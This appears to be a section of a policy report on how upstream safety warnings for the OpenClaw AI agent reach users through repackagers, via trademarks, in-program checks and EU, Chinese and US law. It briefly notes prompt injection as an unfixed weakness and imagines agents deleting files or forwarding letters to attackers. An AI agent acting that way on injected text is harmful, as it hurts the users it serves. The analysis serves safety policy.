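#### The licence text in Ubuntu

In 2008, Mozilla used its trademark to make Ubuntu, another Linux distribution, show every user a licence agreement when they first opened Firefox. In Launchpad's *AN IRRELEVANT LICENSE IS PRESENTED TO YOU FREE-OF-CHARGE ON STARTUP*, Ubuntu's founder Mark Shuttleworth explained that Mozilla had made this a condition of keeping the Firefox name. Users complained that nobody would read the text, that it referred to closed-source parts irrelevant to them, and that the browser worked whether or not they agreed. Ubuntu also had a version called abrowser,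 which had the same code but not the Firefox name.

Linux Pro Magazine's *Mozilla Resolves EULA Dispute* describes the compromise, a welcome page with a link to the legal text. Users lost little when the text moved there. A project that uses its trademark to require a notice should therefore save that requirement for a short warning about a real danger. The Ubuntu case also shows that a project can get such a warning on the screen through its trademark, which it cannot do through the MIT licence.

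#### OpenClaw's name

OpenClaw's developers gave up the project's first name after Anthropic's lawyers asked them to reconsider it. Before adopting the present name, they ran trademark searches, which OpenClaw reported "came back clear". OpenClaw's *Credits* gives the licence as MIT and the copyright holder as the OpenClaw Foundation. It is unclear whether the foundation sets any conditions for using the name. In its *ZeroClaw Trademark Policy* (2026), ZeroClaw Labs claims the name and logo of another agent project, ZeroClaw, as trademarks and lists forks it considers unauthorised.

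A policy on using the OpenClaw name could affect Alibaba Cloud's and DigitalOcean's ready-made images, which use the name to attract customers. It would have much less effect on QClaw, Kimi Claw or MaxClaw, which have their own names. Their makers could probably still say truthfully that the products are built on OpenClaw.

The foundation could also require products that carry the name to pass an automated test, as Google does with Android. The test might check that the gateway refuses connections without a credential and that every new customer sees the warning. But even Google's tests miss a lot, and volunteers would have less time than Google has to investigate makers that cheat.

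### Warnings and limits in the program

Code usually survives repackaging, so a project can turn its most important warnings into checks in the program. OpenClaw, for example, refuses to start with a placeholder password. A distributor that wants to remove this check has to edit the program and repeat the edit with each new version. Some distributors still do this, such as docker-library, which edits Redis's source code to turn protected mode off in the official image.

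A strict check can backfire if it leaves a distributor with no acceptable way to build its product. The distributor may then delete the check, as phone makers did with Google's "never allow" rules, or stay on an old version without it. The upstream project therefore needs to offer a safe alternative, as OpenClaw's developers did for containers.

OpenClaw's `--accept-risk` flag both allows installation without questions and counts as accepting the risk. The developers could separate the two, so that a script can finish the installation but the person who will use the agent still has to accept the risk.

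#### One warning, from upstream to a customer

Suppose an open-source agent has this warning: "This agent is for one trusted person. Anyone who can message it can use everything it can reach." A company called Deskmate hosts the agent for small businesses.

1. Deskmate's script installs the agent on a server for each customer. The program records the warning as unanswered.
2. Maria, an accountant, signs in and tries to connect her mailbox. The program holds the connection and sends Deskmate's website the text of the warning with its version number. The website displays the text in Deskmate's own design.
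3. Maria accepts. The program saves her account name, the date, the version of the warning and the fact that she accepted it for her mailbox.
4. Two weeks later her assistant, Tom, messages the agent. The program notices a second sender and pauses. Maria learns that Tom could have the agent read her email and write in her name. She can block him, give him a separate agent or let him share hers.
5. The upstream developers later add payments and rewrite the warning to cover them. The version number changes, so the program asks Maria again before it makes a payment. It wouldn't ask again after a spelling correction.

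The fourth step matters most because the warning reaches Maria when it applies to her and comes with a safer choice. OpenClaw's original warning appeared once, during installation, when she might not have known that Tom would use the agent.

Deskmate could still write a few lines of code that accept every warning automatically, which would be legal under the MIT licence. But a programmer would have to do it deliberately, and the saved record would show that Maria had accepted the warning before she first signed in. If Deskmate edited the program itself to remove the check, the hash in its SBOM would no longer match upstream's. A mismatch alone wouldn't prove anything, because harmless changes also alter the hash, but it would give a careful customer a reason to ask what Deskmate had changed.

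### Early notice of flaws

Upstream developers can also tell distributors about a serious flaw before publishing the details, as Google does with phone makers, so that the distributors' fixes are ready by the day of publication. OpenClaw has about six advisories a day, so its developers could do this only for the worst flaws. They would also have to decide which distributors to trust, since a single leak would help attackers against every product on the notification list. Telling only large companies would put small distributors and their users at greater risk.

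A project can bargain with early notice of fixes even if it has no trademark. It could give early notice only to distributors that tell their users which upstream version they have, install fixes within an agreed time and pass on the main warnings. It would stop notifying a distributor that broke these terms, though this would be awkward because the distributor's customers would then get their fixes later.

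### What volunteers can afford

All of this takes time, and many open-source developers are unpaid. Software can generate an SBOM with each release, but a person has to decide whether a flaw affects a product, answer requests to use the project's name and judge who may receive early notice. Mozilla had staff for this work, but weekend projects like the early OpenClaw don't.

A small project should probably start by making the program check for its one or two most dangerous settings. These checks take little work once written, and they protect people who have no security tools and never read the documentation. Naming the right component in each advisory also takes little work. A trademark policy can wait until companies want to use the project's name, but the developers should write it before those companies build products around the name.

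## What the law requires of companies that repackage software

An upstream project can withhold its name or its early notices from a careless distributor, but a government can fine the distributor. Three European Union laws matter most here, and all three can apply to companies outside Europe that sell there. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products. The AI Act (2024) regulates AI models and certain risky uses of AI.

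The first two laws make the company that puts its name on a product responsible for all of it, including the code it got for free. None of the laws requires a distributor to repeat the original project's warnings.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark, even free of charge. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the act treats a company that assembles components into a new product under its own name as the manufacturer of the whole, even if others wrote the parts. That would cover the makers of desktop agents like QClaw if they sell in the EU. A contract that calls such a company a "neutral technical service platform", as Tencent Cloud's does, wouldn't change this.

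The act uses "distributor" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a seller that leaves the product's properties unchanged. A shop that sells laptops with an agent app already installed, and doesn't alter the app, mainly has to check that the maker has supplied the required safety marking and instructions. If the shop sells the app under its own name, the act treats it as the manufacturer.

A company that repackages software also becomes its manufacturer if it makes a *substantial modification*, a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Turning off the app's approval prompts might well qualify. A security fix normally doesn't, but a new feature can if it gives attackers another way in.

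### Checking components and telling upstream

Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they build other people's components into their products, including free ones. The act's suggestions include checking whether a component gets regular security updates, looking it up in public databases of flaws and running extra tests.

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the component's maintainer, fix it in its own product and share any fix it has written. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance waives the report if the maintainer already knows about the flaw, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on that maintainer for new versions or fixes. A company that forked OpenClaw and stopped relying on its developers for updates could therefore fix a flaw in the code it copied without telling them, even though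 OpenClaw might still have the same flaw.

The rules on updates address patch lag. Products must go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", and manufacturers must fix any found later "without delay". Security updates should install automatically by default where this suits the product. Manufacturers must keep providing fixes for a minimum of five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. If OpenClaw's developers stopped maintaining it, companies selling products built on it would have to fix the code themselves.

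Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials, but they don't have to show it to customers. So someone who buys a renamed agent may still not learn that it contains OpenClaw.

One duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and it covers products already on sale. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must:

1. send an early warning within 24 hours to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency;
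2. send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
3. send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If the flaw is in a component, the reporting duty applies only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The canvas flaw that 360 found in Claw1 wouldn't have had to be reported without evidence of an attack. Selling the product with that flaw could still break the rules that start in 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

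### Secure defaults, and a flaw nobody can fully fix

Products must come with a "secure by default configuration", except where a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a custom-made product. The manufacturer has to assess the risks of its own product and choose settings that deal with them. The act doesn't list the right settings for each kind of software.

An agent for beginners with its sandbox off would be hard to defend under this rule. Cursor's developers would need a good reason to leave Workspace Trust off, and the loss of AI features in untrusted folders might not be enough. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that manufacturers can't base the assessment on cost, commercial strategy or their own tolerance for risk.

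The act ties its ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities to the manufacturer's risk assessment, and Orrick reports that the guidance accepts that nobody can eliminate risk entirely. A literal reading of the ban could rule out every agent that reads text from strangers, because prompt injection is a known weakness with no complete fix. If the available measures can't deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. For an agent, that could mean requiring approval before every payment, or blocking the part that reads email from strangers from accessing private files.

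Manufacturers have little official help in deciding how much they must do to comply. The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 isn't binding, and on that date there was no officially recognised technical standard that companies could follow to be presumed compliant, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that ENISA released a playbook on secure design and defaults three days later.

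### What users must learn about the risks

The act comes closest to protecting the upstream project's written caveats where it lists the information manufacturers must give users. They must state the product's intended purpose, explain how to use it securely, and describe any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks.

The definition of intended purpose includes what a company says in its advertising, so a company can't narrow that purpose in small print while advertising a broader one. MiniMax, for example, promoted MaxClaw for customer service. If the act covers an agent promoted that way, its maker has to consider the risk from customers' messages, regardless of the use the upstream developers intended.

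The text must be clear and in a language that users can easily understand. But the manufacturer may put it online, and the act doesn't require a warning to appear before installation or when a user connects a mailbox. A company could therefore comply by publishing a good explanation of prompt injection on a help page that few customers visit. That warning would count as *moved*, in the terms used earlier.

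### Free projects and their stewards

Volunteers who write OpenClaw code or package programs for Debian don't become manufacturers if nobody makes money from supplying the software. Publishing free software on a site like GitHub isn't commercial in itself. Supplying it can become commercial if the supplier charges for it, uses it to make money from other services, or requires personal data for reasons unrelated to security or compatibility.

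The act creates a category with lighter duties, the *open-source software steward*, for organisations that provide sustained support for free software meant for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation may be one. Stewards must have a policy for secure development and handling flaws, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. They don't face administrative fines for breaching these duties, as the European Commission confirms on its open-source page.

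A steward doesn't have to write warnings for end users. OpenClaw's developers could shorten their security notice again without breaking the act, and companies that relied on the old notice would have to work out the risks for themselves.

### Agents in a browser

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that people install or otherwise run on their own systems. Under the guidance, a phone app is a product, but a web application used only through a browser usually isn't. If an installed app depends on server software that its manufacturer developed, the act covers that software too.

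QClaw's desktop app would therefore be in scope, and so would a phone app like JVS Claw together with the maker's own server software. DuClaw, which needs only a browser, probably wouldn't be. Ready-made images for rented servers, such as DigitalOcean's, are harder to classify because the customer operates the software on the provider's computer.

Another EU law, NIS2, applies to medium-sized and large cloud providers, but it deals mainly with the security of their own systems. This leaves a gap for hosted services, where written caveats are easiest to lose.

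### Who pays for damage

The Product Liability Directive has no such gap. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, make clear that software counts as a product whether people install it or use it through the cloud (European Union, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024). The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

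A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's instructions, presentation and foreseeable uses, and the needs of its intended users. If a company advertises an agent to people with no technical knowledge, the court can judge the agent's safety by what those people need.

When a company builds free, non-commercial software into a product it sells, injured people can claim against the company but not against the volunteers who wrote the software. *Software providers beware*, from heise online, adds that a commercial supplier of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the final product, and that the scope of the open-source exemption is still under discussion.

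The directive also gives companies a reason to follow upstream's advisories. A company can avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but this is hard to argue about a flaw that OpenClaw's developers had already disclosed publicly. A company that is able to supply updates can be liable for a missing safety update. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

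### The AI Act's information for app makers

The AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to tell app makers what a model can do and where its limits are. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The information is similar to a compulsory model card, but the model's maker has to give it only to companies that build on the model. For most apps, the Act doesn't require those companies to pass it on to their users.

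An exemption covers models released under a free and open-source licence whose weights, design and instructions for use are public, unless they are powerful enough for the act to class them as a systemic risk. Someone who fine-tunes a model usually takes on a model maker's duties only if the change is large. Commission guidelines from 2025 set the usual threshold at fine-tuning that uses a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Most of the derived models on Hugging Face with sparse or missing model cards are probably far below that threshold.

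The act is stricter about *high-risk systems*, such as AI that screens job applicants. Their makers must give the organisations that use them detailed instructions, including known risks. These duties pass to another company if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original maker must then give that company the information it needs, unless the maker had clearly ruled out such a change. In this one situation, a statement of intended use legally protects the upstream developer.

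Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act to simplify how it takes effect (European Commission, *Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025), and the proposal included later dates for these duties.

### One agent under all three laws

Suppose that in January 2028 an Irish company called Marlow launches a desktop app that contains OpenClaw. Marlow charges €9 a month and advertises the app to families as an assistant that "sorts out your email and your files". Marlow is the manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. The table applies the act to the caveats that OpenClaw had in early 2026.

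| Upstream caveat | Marlow's position | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| A bad prompt can trick the agent | Must pass on the substance | Explain the remaining risk in its own words |
| The agent is for one trusted operator | Must pass on, or remove the risk | Warn families, or give each person a separate agent |
| Use a sandbox and few tools | May replace | Turn on the sandbox and limit the tools |
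| Keep secrets out of reach | May replace in part | Block folders with passwords, and explain what the agent can still reach |
| The gateway requires a credential | Must keep, or replace with equal protection | Use its own secure login |
| Upstream's record of flaws | Must replace | Fix the flaws and publish its own notices |
| Choose the strongest model | No specific rule | Consider the model in its risk assessment |
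| Not for people without basic security knowledge | No rule requires this sentence | Make the app safe enough for beginners |
| A hobby project in beta | No rule | Leave it out |
| "Continue?" before installation | No rule requires a question | Ask anyway, before the user connects a mailbox |

If Marlow offered the same agent only through a browser, the act would probably require none of this. Marlow would still have a reason to do most of it, because the company could be liable for damage.

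Anna, a customer, gives the app access to her computer. Whether she can claim under the directive depends on what goes wrong, assuming that she can show a defect:

| What the agent does | Can Anna claim? |
|---|---|
| Deletes the only copies of her family photos | Yes, for instance for the cost of recovering them |
| Deletes photos that she can restore from a free backup | Probably not, because she has lost no money |
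| Deletes files that she also uses for her freelance work | No |
| Forwards private letters to an attacker | Not under this directive, though data-protection law may help |
| Spends €800 on the wrong flights | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The third row would also exclude Luo, the Shanghai consultant who reported that QClaw had erased his clients' reports, if this had happened in Europe. The harms in the fourth and fifth rows are among the most likely results of a prompt injection, so the directive is weakest against the harms most relevant to OpenClaw's main warning.

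If Anna has a claim, it would be against Marlow, not OpenClaw's volunteers. Marlow couldn't use its terms of service to limit its liability to her, as Tencent Cloud tries to do with its $100 cap. A court could reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning at the moment of deletion. This gives Marlow a financial reason, absent from the Cyber Resilience Act, to show warnings where people will see them.

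The AI Act adds few obligations for Marlow as long as it sells the app as a household assistant. The company that supplies the model must tell Marlow about the model's limitations. If Marlow advertised the app to employers for sorting job applications, it would probably count as the maker of a high-risk system and have to document and explain far more.

Anna may still not learn about some of the model's limitations. Suppose the model's maker warns that it often gets drug doses wrong. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require Marlow to pass on this warning, because the problem isn't a cybersecurity risk. General product safety rules may cover it as a danger to health. A tendency to misread train timetables probably falls under no rule.

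### Safety data sheets for chemicals

Chemical suppliers in the EU have a much more direct duty to pass on warnings. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, anyone who supplies a hazardous chemical to a business must provide a *safety data sheet*. The sheet has 16 fixed sections, covering subjects such as hazards, first aid, storage and disposal. A paint maker that mixes a hazardous solvent into its paint must prepare a sheet for the paint if the paint is hazardous too.

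When a supplier learns of a new hazard after a sale, it must update the safety data sheet and send it to every business it supplied in the previous 12 months. Customers must also report new information about hazards to their suppliers. A similar system for AI agents would give every distributor a document with the same headings, including intended users, safe settings and remaining risks.

The comparison fails partly because a solvent supplier has a list of customers and sells them a product that is equally flammable in every warehouse. OpenClaw's developers don't know who has copied their code, and an agent's risks change when a distributor switches on a sandbox or connects a mailbox. A sheet the developers wrote in March could be wrong about a product by April, even if nobody had changed the text.

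Safety data sheets are also mainly for workplaces. Someone who buys paint in a shop normally gets a label with short standard warnings and symbols. A label would be the better model for QClaw's home users. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to set rules for security labels and symbols, so the EU could introduce such a label without passing a new law.

### Binding rules in China and the United States

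Besides the official warnings about OpenClaw, China has binding rules that affect companies selling agents. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days and notify the supplier if a flaw is in an upstream component. They must also tell affected users, explicitly including downstream manufacturers, how to fix flaws. These rules go further than the European ones in requiring companies to pass warnings down the supply chain.

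China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer generative AI services to the public to state which people, situations and uses each service suits. A company can write this description itself, so it could still replace "not for beginners" with "for everyone".

The United States has no general federal law that requires secure defaults in consumer software, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2013 it settled a case against HTC America, alleging that HTC's changes to Android let apps get around the permission system and that its user manuals were therefore misleading. HTC had to fix the flaws and accept independent security reviews for 20 years. The case shows that a distributor can face FTC action if it still tells users they have a protection that its own changes to the code have broken.

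In the US, compensation for harm depends mostly on state law. Sellers can be liable for failing to warn about a product's dangers, but courts have disagreed on whether software is a product.

### Objections from open-source groups and industry

In the open letter *Open Source and the Cyber Resilience Act*, the Eclipse Foundation and eleven other open-source organisations called the draft act an "unnecessary economic and technological risk" to the EU. Critics feared that it would deter people from releasing software, according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*.

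The final act addresses much of this. It exempts people who contribute to projects they don't control, leaves out free software that nobody monetises, and protects stewards from fines. But organisations can still find it hard to tell whether they are stewards. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the 2026 guidance doesn't clearly exempt those that provide only incidental support. The act's definition requires sustained support, so a company that once donated a server doesn't seem to be a steward, but the answer is less clear for one that pays two programmers to work on OpenClaw every Friday.

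The Eclipse Foundation (2025) also criticised the act as one-size-fits-all. The criticism is partly unfair, because the required level of security depends on each product's risks. It is stronger for small companies, because even a company with five employees must assess risks, document components and support a product for years. The act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not from fines for most other failures.

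Technology companies wanted clearer limits on which cloud services the act covers, a request made in DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025). Guidance issued since then gives examples, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy still sees a risk of duplicate duties under NIS2. The complaint about duplicate paperwork is fair, but exempting more cloud services would widen the gap in protection for people who use agents through a browser.

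Companies may also respond with long lists of dangers, like the one in Tencent Cloud's contract, that few people read but that help protect the company in court. The laws limit that protection. The Cyber Resilience Act requires secure settings as well as information, and according to the liability directive's recitals, a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. If Marlow left the sandbox off, mentioning it in the terms of service would not be a sufficient defence.
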